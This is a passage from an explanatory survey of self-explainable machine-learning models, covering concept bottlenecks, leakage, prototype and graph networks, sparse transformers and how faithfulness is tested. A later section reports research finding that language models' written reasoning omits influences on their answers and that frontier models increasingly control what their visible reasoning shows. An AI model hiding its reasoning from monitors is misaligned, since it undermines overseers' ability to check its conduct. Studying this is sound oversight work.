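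A saliency map does not make a classifier self-explainable, because a separate method draws the map afterwards and the classifier never uses it. Erasing or redrawing the map for a photograph labelled "wolf" would not change the label. The map may be accurate, but it is only an estimate of what happened inside the classifier.

A short list of rules passes:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse the loan.
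2. Otherwise, if the applicant's debts exceed half their income, refuse it.
3. Otherwise, approve it.

The explanation for each decision is the first rule that applies, and deleting rule 2 would change the outcome for some applicants. In a small decision tree, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no questions that led to the decision. Rule lists and trees both become hard to read as they grow; a tree ten questions deep, for example, can have 1,024 endings. They also need meaningful inputs, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel explains very little about why an algorithm classified a photograph as a wolf.

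### Adding up one feature at a time

An additive model gives each feature its own function and adds the results:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K)

In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues use a small neural network for each function and train all the networks together. Each network has only one input, so a person can draw it as a curve. To reproduce a prediction, the reader finds the height of each curve at its input's value and adds the heights. The curves therefore describe the model exactly, however complicated the networks are.

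The curves sometimes need sharp jumps to fit real data. Ordinary ReLU networks tended to smooth out these jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues designed a neuron that multiplies its input by eʷ instead of w. A small change in w can then make the curve much steeper.

An additive model cannot represent features that act together if each of its functions takes only one feature. Suppose two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Each drug alone must add 0 to the patient's risk score, so both together also add 0. Some additive models solve this by including functions of two features, which people can still draw as coloured grids. But 20 features form 190 pairs, so the designer must choose a few pairs or accept a much longer explanation.

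### Weights that change with the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the sum but let its weights vary from one input to the next:

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly a feature is present, and θᵢ(x) is the weight that a neural network gives it for this input. Suppose a loan applicant has a debt of 0.6 and an income of 0.8, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The network gives debt a weight of −2 and income a weight of 3. The score is −1.2 + 2.4 = 1.2. If the lender approves every score above 0, the applicant gets the loan. The explanation is that income added 2.4 points and debt took away 1.2.

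The formula alone guarantees almost nothing, because any black box can be written this way. Take any network F, set the weight of debt to 0 and set the weight of income to F(x) divided by income. The sum is then F(x). To make the weights meaningful, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require them to be stable. For every input x₀, there must be a distance δ > 0 and a number L such that:

if ‖x − x₀‖ < δ, then ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

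Suppose the applicant's income rises from 0.80 to 0.81. With a weight of 3, the score should rise by 0.03. If the weight fell to 2 at the same time, the score would drop to 0.42, and the explanation would badly mislead anyone who relied on it. With L = 1, the two weights together can move by at most 0.01, so the score rises by between 0.02 and 0.04. With L = 5, the score could still fall slightly. The definition does not limit L, so a network can satisfy it and still have weights that are little use for predicting the effect of a change.

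Training includes a penalty for any difference between the weights and the rate at which the output changes with the features. When the features are the inputs, the penalty is ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖. A setting controls how much the penalty counts compared with accuracy. The penalty encourages stable weights on the training examples but does not guarantee them on new inputs.

For images, the network also learns the features. It is trained to represent each image with a few features that are enough to reconstruct it. People then interpret each feature by looking at the images in which it is strongest. On handwritten digits, one feature seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on the digits and on several tables of data.

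B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, build the weights into each neuron. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum is the length of the input times the length of the weights times the cosine of the angle between them. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of its weights at 1 and raises the size of the cosine to a power B, keeping its sign:

output = ‖x‖ × |cos|ᴮ × sign(cos)

A B-cos neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2 outputs 5 for the input (3, 4), which has length 5 and points in the same direction as the weights, giving a cosine of 1. The input (5, 0) has the same length but a cosine of only 0.6, so the neuron outputs 5 × 0.6² = 1.8, while an ordinary neuron would output 3. During training, the B-cos neuron can therefore produce a large output only if its weights come to resemble the pattern it responds to.

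The output of 1.8 is also an ordinary weighted sum with the weights (0.36, 0.48), which are the original weights times the cosine. In a network made only of such neurons, multiplying these adjusted weights through all the layers gives a single weight for each input value, and the input values times these weights add up exactly to the output. The explanation is a picture of the weights, which looks like a saliency map but describes the calculation itself. According to the survey by Gao and colleagues, researchers have since converted existing language models to this design by altering their layers and training them further.

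Some models restrict the weights to 0 and 1 to select part of the input and discard the rest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that always keeps exactly K parts. For example, one network might choose 10 words from a 200-word film review, and another might use only those 10 to decide whether the review is positive. The 10 words are the explanation, but they do not show how the second network used them. They may also not be a sufficient reason for the decision, because changing one of the other 190 words could make the first network choose differently. Researchers have trained some newer networks specifically to give sufficient reasons.

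### Concepts that people can correct

In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns the input into a list of named concepts, and another calculates the output from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested such models in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

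A radiologist can correct the concepts and see a new result. Suppose the second step is:

severity = 0.1 + 1.5 × bone spur + 1 × narrowed joint

The model gives "bone spur" a value of 0.9 and "narrowed joint" 0.3, so the severity is 1.75. The radiologist notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.4. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

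Correcting a concept has no effect on the answer if the model merely reports the two side by side. Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the concepts and the diagnosis separately from the same X-ray. Its concepts might look just as informative to a radiologist, but the network is not self-explainable by the definition used here, because changing "bone spur" to 0 would not change the diagnosis.

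The explanation describes how the model predicts the severity of a disease, not what causes the disease. In one of Koh and colleagues' examples, swelling is a symptom of arthritis but not a cause. The model can still use swelling to predict severity, and correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the prediction. But this doesn't mean that reducing the swelling would cure the arthritis.

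The two steps can be trained separately or together. Training them together lets the model adjust its concepts to improve the final answer, which reduced the error on birds from 24% to 20%. It can also cause concept leakage, where a concept carries information that its name does not cover.

Every training example needs labels for its concepts as well as for the answer. Ten concepts for each of 36,369 knee X-rays come to more than 360,000 labels. The labels for the birds were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings, presumably even in photographs where the wings are hidden. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) calls the need for labels one of the main limitations of these models. It describes a way to avoid this labelling by starting with a list of concept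 words and representing each one using CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

A prototype network uses examples instead of named concepts. Ji and colleagues describe it as making predictions by comparing the input with representative cases learned during training. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of images. For instance, one part of a new photograph might have a similarity of 0.9 to a cardinal's head in a training photograph, and another part a similarity of 0.2 to a cardinal's wing. If the weights are 4 and 3, the score for "cardinal" is 4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.2 = 4.2. The network predicts the species with the highest score, and the explanation is the matching pairs of image parts and their scores. This method needs no concept labels, but parts that the network scores as similar may not look similar to a person.

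### Language models with fewer connections

Language models are harder to make self-explainable because no short list of features or concepts covers everything people write about. The survey by Gao and colleagues groups the attempts into five types, which use readable mathematical functions, named concepts, separable internal quantities, specialised modules, or sparsity (leaving most of the network unused or unconnected).

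Backpack language models, for example, learn several fixed vectors for each word, which can represent its different meanings. To predict the next word, the model adds up the vectors of the words so far, with weights that depend on the context. A person can inspect one meaning of a word and edit it without retraining the whole model. However, a sum of fixed meanings may be unable to express how words change each other's meaning.

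Many large models already contain separate modules called experts, with a router that chooses which ones process each token. The router's choices are visible, but developers usually train it to spread the work evenly, so an expert need not correspond to any subject or skill. Gao and colleagues describe several projects that try to make experts more specialised, some of which use hundreds of thousands of very small experts.

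In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed connections from small transformers while training them on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually keeping fewer of them. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated calculations.

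They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping its loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They removed a part by fixing it at its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

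In Python, a piece of text that starts with a single quotation mark must end with one, and the same is true of double quotation marks. The circuit for this task has only nine connections and works as follows:

1. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind.
2. Another neuron is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
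4. The model outputs the matching closing mark.

The circuit still did the task with everything else removed, and removing only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This explanation implies that the model should fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. The sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

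These models are less clearly self-explainable than a concept bottleneck. The circuit is part of the computation, but the descriptions of its neurons came from people who studied it after training. A researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits that the team examined closely. The more complicated ones were only partly understandable, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, uses a language model to explain individual weights across all the training data instead of one task at a time.

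The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with functions that translate between the two. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. These preliminary results suggest that a sparse model could help explain an ordinary model, which needs less computing power to run.

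### Language models built on concepts

The company Guide Labs took a different approach with an 8-billion-parameter model. Its February 2026 announcement, *Steerling-8B*, presents the model as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, human concepts and its training data. Guide Labs followed with a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June.

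Before a language model outputs a token, it has a long list of numbers called a hidden state, from which it calculates a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The final calculation is linear, so the score for each token splits in the same way. A user who asks whether to put all their savings into one stock can see that the concepts "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets" contributed to the answer. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token. Guide Labs can also strengthen or weaken a concept while the model is running, without retraining the model.

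The split is always exact, but only because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Suppose the named concepts contribute 2 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 2 and the remainder 1. If the named part were lowered to 1 and the remainder recalculated, the remainder would rise to 2 and the total would still be 5. Changing a concept affects the output only if the remainder stays fixed. The explanation is therefore useful only to the extent that the remainder is small. During training, Guide Labs randomly removed the remainder so that the model would rely on the concepts. By Guide Labs' measure, named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the output, but that figure does not separate the two.

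The other two kinds of tracing are post-hoc explanations. To find which input tokens mattered, Guide Labs calculates how the score changes as each token gradually replaces a blank. The model was trained with masked blanks, so this calculation is more meaningful than it would be for most language models, but the output does not depend on the calculation. To trace an answer to training data, Guide Labs searches for similar passages. It states that similarity does not show that the passages caused the answer.

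The training set was too large to label by hand, so Guide Labs used language models to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into 33,732 concepts and trained another model to label about 11 billion passages. It then tested 100 of the concepts on people, who saw only the words most strongly associated with each one. Participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and rated 17% as incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by other people 3.50. Most of the automatic names seem reasonable, but with so many concepts, even a small share of bad names would mean hundreds of misleading explanations.

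### Does an explanation cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth. Her claim was mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. She found that complicated models often do little better on this kind of data than much simpler ones. People can also spot errors in the data more easily when they can read the model, and fixing them makes the next version more accurate.

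She also had a theoretical reason. Many models usually fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to read. According to Guide Labs, Semenova and colleagues found in 2022 that these sets of equally good models are large in practice. A large set makes a readable model more likely but does not guarantee that one exists for a given task or that anyone can find it.

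Results from Agarwal and colleagues and from Koh and colleagues allow a direct comparison. The simple models are linear or logistic regression and a decision tree, and the table shows the better result of the two. The unrestricted models for the first four tasks are deep networks and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

| Task | Measure | Simple | Self-explainable network | Unrestricted |
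|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | AUC, higher is better | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.844 |
| Credit card fraud | AUC, higher is better | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| House prices | error, lower is better | 0.720 | 0.562 | 0.492 |
| Credit scores | error, lower is better | 4.344 | 3.490 | 3.324 |
| Arthritis in X-rays | error, lower is better | – | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Bird species | share wrong, lower is better | – | 19.9% | 17.5% |

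Rudin's claim holds up well for fraud, where even logistic regression comes close to the best result. In intensive care, the additive network almost matches a deep network, which scored 0.832, but logistic regression is clearly worse than both. For house prices, the additive network's error is 14% higher than the deep network's. One reason may be that the additive network adds separate curves for latitude and longitude, so it cannot raise its price predictions for San Francisco without also raising them elsewhere at the same longitude.

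For images, how much accuracy is lost depends on whether the concepts contain everything the task needs. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to decide the grade, so a model that uses only those concepts loses little accuracy. It also needed far fewer X-rays to reach the same accuracy. The bird attributes leave out some useful details. The fairest comparison for birds is with the network that learned the same concepts but did not have to use them. That network got 16.2% wrong, so requiring the answer to depend only on the concepts added 3.7 percentage points of error.

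Any loss of accuracy from using concepts is harder to measure in language models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Six other models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, but they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the concepts alone.

Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without concepts, using different amounts of computing power, and concluded that concepts worsen performance slightly, by an amount that does not grow with scale. This is better evidence because the models in each pair had the same basic design and data. However, the concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling-8B. Guide Labs says this handicaps the smallest models and probably makes the improvement with scale look faster than it is. The full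 model also did slightly worse than expected from the small models' results, with a loss of 2.72 instead of 2.61.

Rudin's argument was about high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical diagnosis, where the data often fit in a table. The evidence mostly supports her there, but her argument does not carry over directly to language models. OpenAI's sparse models needed at least 100 times the computing power to get readable circuits. Steerling-8B needed concept labels for over a trillion tokens, and part of every answer still comes from unnamed concepts and a remainder.

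## When can a model's own explanation be trusted?

In a self-explainable algorithm, changing the explanation changes the output. This is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Suppose the concept model for knee X-rays gives "bone spur" a value of 0.9 and predicts severe arthritis. A radiologist would want to know:

- whether the 0.9 really determined the prediction (faithfulness)
- whether the 0.9 measures bone spurs and nothing else (meaning)
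- whether seeing the 0.9 makes it easier to notice a wrong prediction (usefulness)

A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

### How to measure faithfulness

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews over 110 ways of explaining language-processing models and finds no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers usually define it by whatever test they run, so their results are often incompatible.

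Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only how convincing it is. In one experiment that Lyu and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to give almost no visible weight to words such as "he" and "she", so its explanations looked free of bias even though it still relied on gender.

A common way to test an explanation is to delete the words it marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. But a sentence with missing words is unlike the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. Retraining the model on the shortened inputs avoids this problem, but then the test evaluates a different model.

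In another test, a person or a program tries to predict the model's output from the explanation. A good score may only mean that the explanation gives the answer away. If the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, an explanation containing "not" is a strong hint that the model answered "yes", even if the explanation describes nothing the model did.

The cleanest way to test an explanation is to train the model on data where only one feature can predict the label. Researchers randomly label film reviews "positive" or "negative", then change every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Any model that beats chance must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to highlight them. Lyu and colleagues recommend this kind of test only as a sanity check, because a method that passes it may still fail on ordinary data.

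Stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, is not a reliable measure of faithfulness, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built their self-explaining networks around it. A model might recognise one cat by its ears and a very similar cat by its body. Its explanations should then differ, and a method that made them agree would be wrong.

### Concepts that carry extra information

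Comparing a model's concept values with people's labels is not enough to check what a concept means. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a second network to decide from those two values whether a digit is odd or even. They had removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". If the values had carried only this information, the second network would have been right about half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

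The extra information came from the exact probabilities. A nine looks a little like a four, so the first network might give it a 0.1 probability of being a four, while a zero might get 0.001. Both values mean "not a four", but the difference helps the second network tell the digits apart. This is called concept leakage, and it occurred even though the first network was not trained on the odd-or-even task.

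Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used a label that depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts and was positive if at least two of them were true. Two of the concepts don't determine the label when they disagree, so a model using only those two can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, meaning that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. But a model limited to two concept values, and trained on the concepts and the label together, reached an AUC of 0.999 because it had encoded the missing concept in those two values.

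They also tried to prevent leakage by adding an unnamed value to hold the missing concept, but it did not reliably capture that concept. Making the concept values uncorrelated did not work either, since uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

### Measuring and reducing leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value c and predicted value ĉ, and a label y whose total uncertainty is H(y):

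leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y))

If a concept's true value removes 20% of the uncertainty about the label and its predicted value removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. A similar score measures how much information a predicted concept contains about the other concepts.

These scores can separate models that perform almost equally on ordinary tests. On one artificial dataset, two models predicted the concepts with 99.3% and 99.5% accuracy and the label with 99.0% and 99.1%. Parisini and colleagues then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. The first model did as well as one trained on true concepts, but the second fell 30 percentage points short because it had been relying on information that the true values do not contain.

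There are several competing measures of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much information about the label is lost when the predicted concept values are rounded to 0 or 1. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the predicted concepts and another on the true ones, and checks whether the first does better. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information-based measure, tested mainly on synthetic data.

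The simplest remedy is to round the concept values. Parisini and colleagues found leakage close to zero in models whose two steps were trained separately, with the values rounded in between. But their scores measure only one concept or one pair at a time, so they could miss information spread over a larger combination. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry more information about an image than one might expect.

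A less drastic remedy is to penalise leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such a penalty helped cut leakage of information about the label by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145. Leakage between concepts also fell, though the penalty did not target it.

### Is some leakage acceptable?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real lists of concepts are almost never complete. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify bird species from only 22 concepts. A model designed to prevent leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time and predicted the named concepts about as well.

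The second model could easily have used only the unnamed values. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to its training that penalises wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values. He then listed the five values that mattered most for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same as in the leak-free model, compared with 2.0 without the extra term.

Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than a leak-free model that is often wrong. He adds that even a leak-free model cannot fully explain its predictions if its list is incomplete. The second claim seems too strong, because the leak-free model's predictions do follow from its 22 values, even though those values cannot explain the bird's real species. The leaky model is clearly better for someone who wants the right species, but its 500 unnamed values are a serious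 gap for someone who has to check why it reached its answer.

Correcting a concept can also make the answer worse. Suppose the knee model, which computes severity as 0.1 + 1.5 × bone spur + 1 × narrowed joint, makes two mistakes:

| | Bone spur | Narrowed joint | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Model's values | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After correcting only the bone spur | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

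The two mistakes cancel out, so a radiologist who fixes only one turns a correct answer into a wrong one. This can happen without leakage. Unnamed values can also cause it, because the final step may have learned to combine them with the model's usual mistakes.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that a model can meet the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed for harmless leakage and still make worse predictions when only some of its concepts are corrected. They then trained bird classifiers with 50 concepts and unnamed values, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved predictions on average, but in 91.2% of the orders, predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. This matters because few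 people would check all 50 concepts.

The harm was small on average. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.0054 at the worst point, compared with 0.0198 after correcting every concept in a model without the extra term. Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. The penalty lowered the worst rise to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

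### When similar patches do not look similar

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the image parts that a prototype network matches also look alike to people. They changed pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to see, to make the network match parts that are obviously different. For example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched another bird's stomach with an even higher score. The network still identified the species correctly in the examples they show, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

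They repeated the attack on 200 correctly classified photographs per network, trying to move any of the five strongest matches. They also tried adversarial training, which shows the network altered images as it learns:

| Base network | Training | Accuracy | Photographs with a moved match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | standard | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
| ResNet-34 | standard | 79.6% | 93.0% |
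| ResNet-34 | adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Adversarial training more than halved the success rate of the attack, but it cost about 20 percentage points of accuracy.

The network's explanations can mislead even when nobody attacks it. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the images came from different sources. The ResNet-18 version was 80.2% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 44.8% accurate on the uncompressed originals. The network had learned to recognise some species partly by their compression marks, but its explanations still showed heads and wings. Compressing random training images from every species raised accuracy on the originals to 76.3%. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, but a developer has to suspect compression first.

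In both experiments, the similarity scores produced the answer, so the explanation was faithful in a narrow sense. But the picture beside each score was misleading because it suggested the wrong reason for the score.

### Graph networks that highlight the wrong part

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as a molecule's atoms and bonds. A self-explainable graph network has one module that selects part of the graph and another that predicts the label from that part. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues examined whether several such networks were as faithful as their design implies, and found limitations in both the networks and the ways of measuring faithfulness.

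Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, explain one cause. Under idealised assumptions, the usual training methods favour the smallest part of a graph that would get the same label by itself. Consider two different rules:

- the graph has at least one edge
- every node in the graph has an edge

A triangle satisfies both rules. A single edge with its two nodes also satisfies both, so it is the explanation under either rule, and a reader cannot tell which one the network uses. A graph with two connected nodes and a third, isolated node breaks the rule that every node has an edge, and the isolated node is the reason. But any of the three nodes would break the rule if it were alone, so the network may highlight one of the connected nodes instead.

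This is not a problem when the label depends on whether the graph contains a certain pattern, such as a ring of atoms, because the smallest part with the same label is then the pattern itself, which is a sufficient reason. For other tasks, Azzolin and colleagues add a second, simpler predictor with human-readable rules to handle properties that do not depend on the graph's shape. The combination matched or outperformed ordinary self-explainable networks on three artificial and five real datasets.

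A worse failure is an explanation with no connection to the real reason. If the selecting module learns to recognise toxic molecules by itself, it could highlight any carbon atom when the molecule is toxic and any hydrogen atom when it is not. The second module then only has to check which element is highlighted, so the predictions can be perfect even though the highlighted atoms explain nothing. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin et al., 2026) shows that many of these networks can reach the best possible accuracy with such explanations. An attacker can plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, and they can also arise naturally.

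Most existing measures of faithfulness can miss meaningless explanations. One kind of measure changes the parts of the graph that are not highlighted and checks that the label stays the same. In the toxic molecule, a few random changes might never touch the atoms that make it toxic, so the explanation would pass. Another kind changes the highlighted part and checks that the label changes. This can be too strict. If the rule is "has at least one edge" and the graph has ten, removing the highlighted edge leaves the label the same, even though that edge was a good reason for it. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, found that an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another. The 2026 paper proposes a measure that reliably flagged the meaningless explanations in its tests, both those planted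 deliberately and those that arose naturally.

### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

The experiments on correcting concepts all used the true values from the dataset, so they show what happens after someone finds a mistake, but not whether anyone would find it. Testing that requires studies with people, and the results so far are discouraging.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a simple linear model. Some could see its weights and others saw only its predictions. Participants who could see the weights of a model with few features were better at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The explanation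 was exact and every feature had a plain meaning, so neither unfaithfulness nor leakage can account for the result.

*HIVE* (Kim et al., 2022) tested explanations of image classifiers, including prototype networks, on nearly 1,000 people. The explanations made people trust predictions even when they were wrong, and did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations also made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether or not it was correct, in tasks such as judging reviews.

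Most of these participants were not experts in the task, and a radiologist may do better with X-rays than a member of the public does with birds. But developers who claim that an explanation supports human oversight should still test it with its intended users, on cases where the model is wrong.

### Does a language model's account of itself count?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and it can also answer questions about what happened inside it, but these are different kinds of evidence. Written reasoning partly shapes the answer, because the model's earlier words are input for its later ones. But the model may also work out the answer internally and write reasoning that has little effect on it. A report about internal states usually has no effect on the output it describes, so it is a post-hoc explanation, even though it comes from the same model.

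*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. This test has the same limit as planting a feature in film reviews. It shows that reasoning can omit an important influence, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

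Written reasoning may be less informative in newer models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. But the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for overseeing models. An OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* by Wang and colleagues, found that the ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If so, the problem is likely to grow as models improve, even if nobody trains them to hide anything.

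A model's reports about its own internal states can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and identifies one pathway that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Training can improve such reports when researchers know the right answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much each feature of an apartment should count. The models could then report these preferences fairly accurately, although no one had told them what they were. Training the models on correct reports about some choices also made their reports about other choices more accurate.

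Li and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models using the results of experiments on their internals as the correct answers. They might remove a word from the input, record how the output changes, and train the model to predict that change. Models generally learned to explain themselves better than other models, even more capable ones, could explain them. This suggests that a model has some useful access to its own workings. But each explanation is still a prediction that someone has to check by running the experiment, and a model trained on questions with known answers may be less reliable on questions without them.

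### What each design can establish

Building the explanation into the computation helps most with making the explanation faithful to what the model computes. The meaning of anything the network learns by itself has to be tested separately, and no design guarantees that people will catch more mistakes.

| Design | Faithful? | Means what it appears to? | Helps people catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
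| Rule list or additive model | yes, by construction | yes, if the inputs are meaningful | not reliably; visible weights made large mistakes harder to notice in one study |
| Concept bottleneck | yes, for the step from concepts to answer | only if tests for leakage find little | corrections can help, but people must first find the mistake |
| Concepts plus unnamed values | partly | only for the named part, and only if tested | some corrections may make the answer worse |
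| Prototype network | yes, for the similarity scores | often not; the pictures can hide the real reason | people tended to trust wrong answers too |
| Self-explainable graph network | not guaranteed | yes for some pattern-finding tasks, otherwise uncertain | a meaningless highlight could hide a mistake |
| Written reasoning | partly, and it can omit important influences | the words are readable but may not match the computation | useful for oversight, but less so as models reason more without it |
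| Trained self-reports | only as far as experiments confirm them | the same | not yet established |

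## Can explanations be proved correct, and can they shorten proofs?

Deleting words or attacking photographs tests an explanation only on the cases someone tries. If the explanation makes a precise claim about the model, a verifier can try to prove the claim for every case it covers. Researchers have proved that certain input features determine a model's decision, and that a small part of a network can behave like the whole network. They have also used explanations of how a network works to prove how accurate it is.

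### Which features settle a decision?

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the model's output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature from the set makes it insufficient. Suppose a model outputs 1 when "(x₁ and x₂) or x₃" is true, and the input is (1, 1, 0). The output is 1, and it stays 1 for any value of x₃ as long as x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Neither x₁ nor x₂ is enough alone, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both give 0. The minimal sufficient reason is therefore x₁ and x₂ together.

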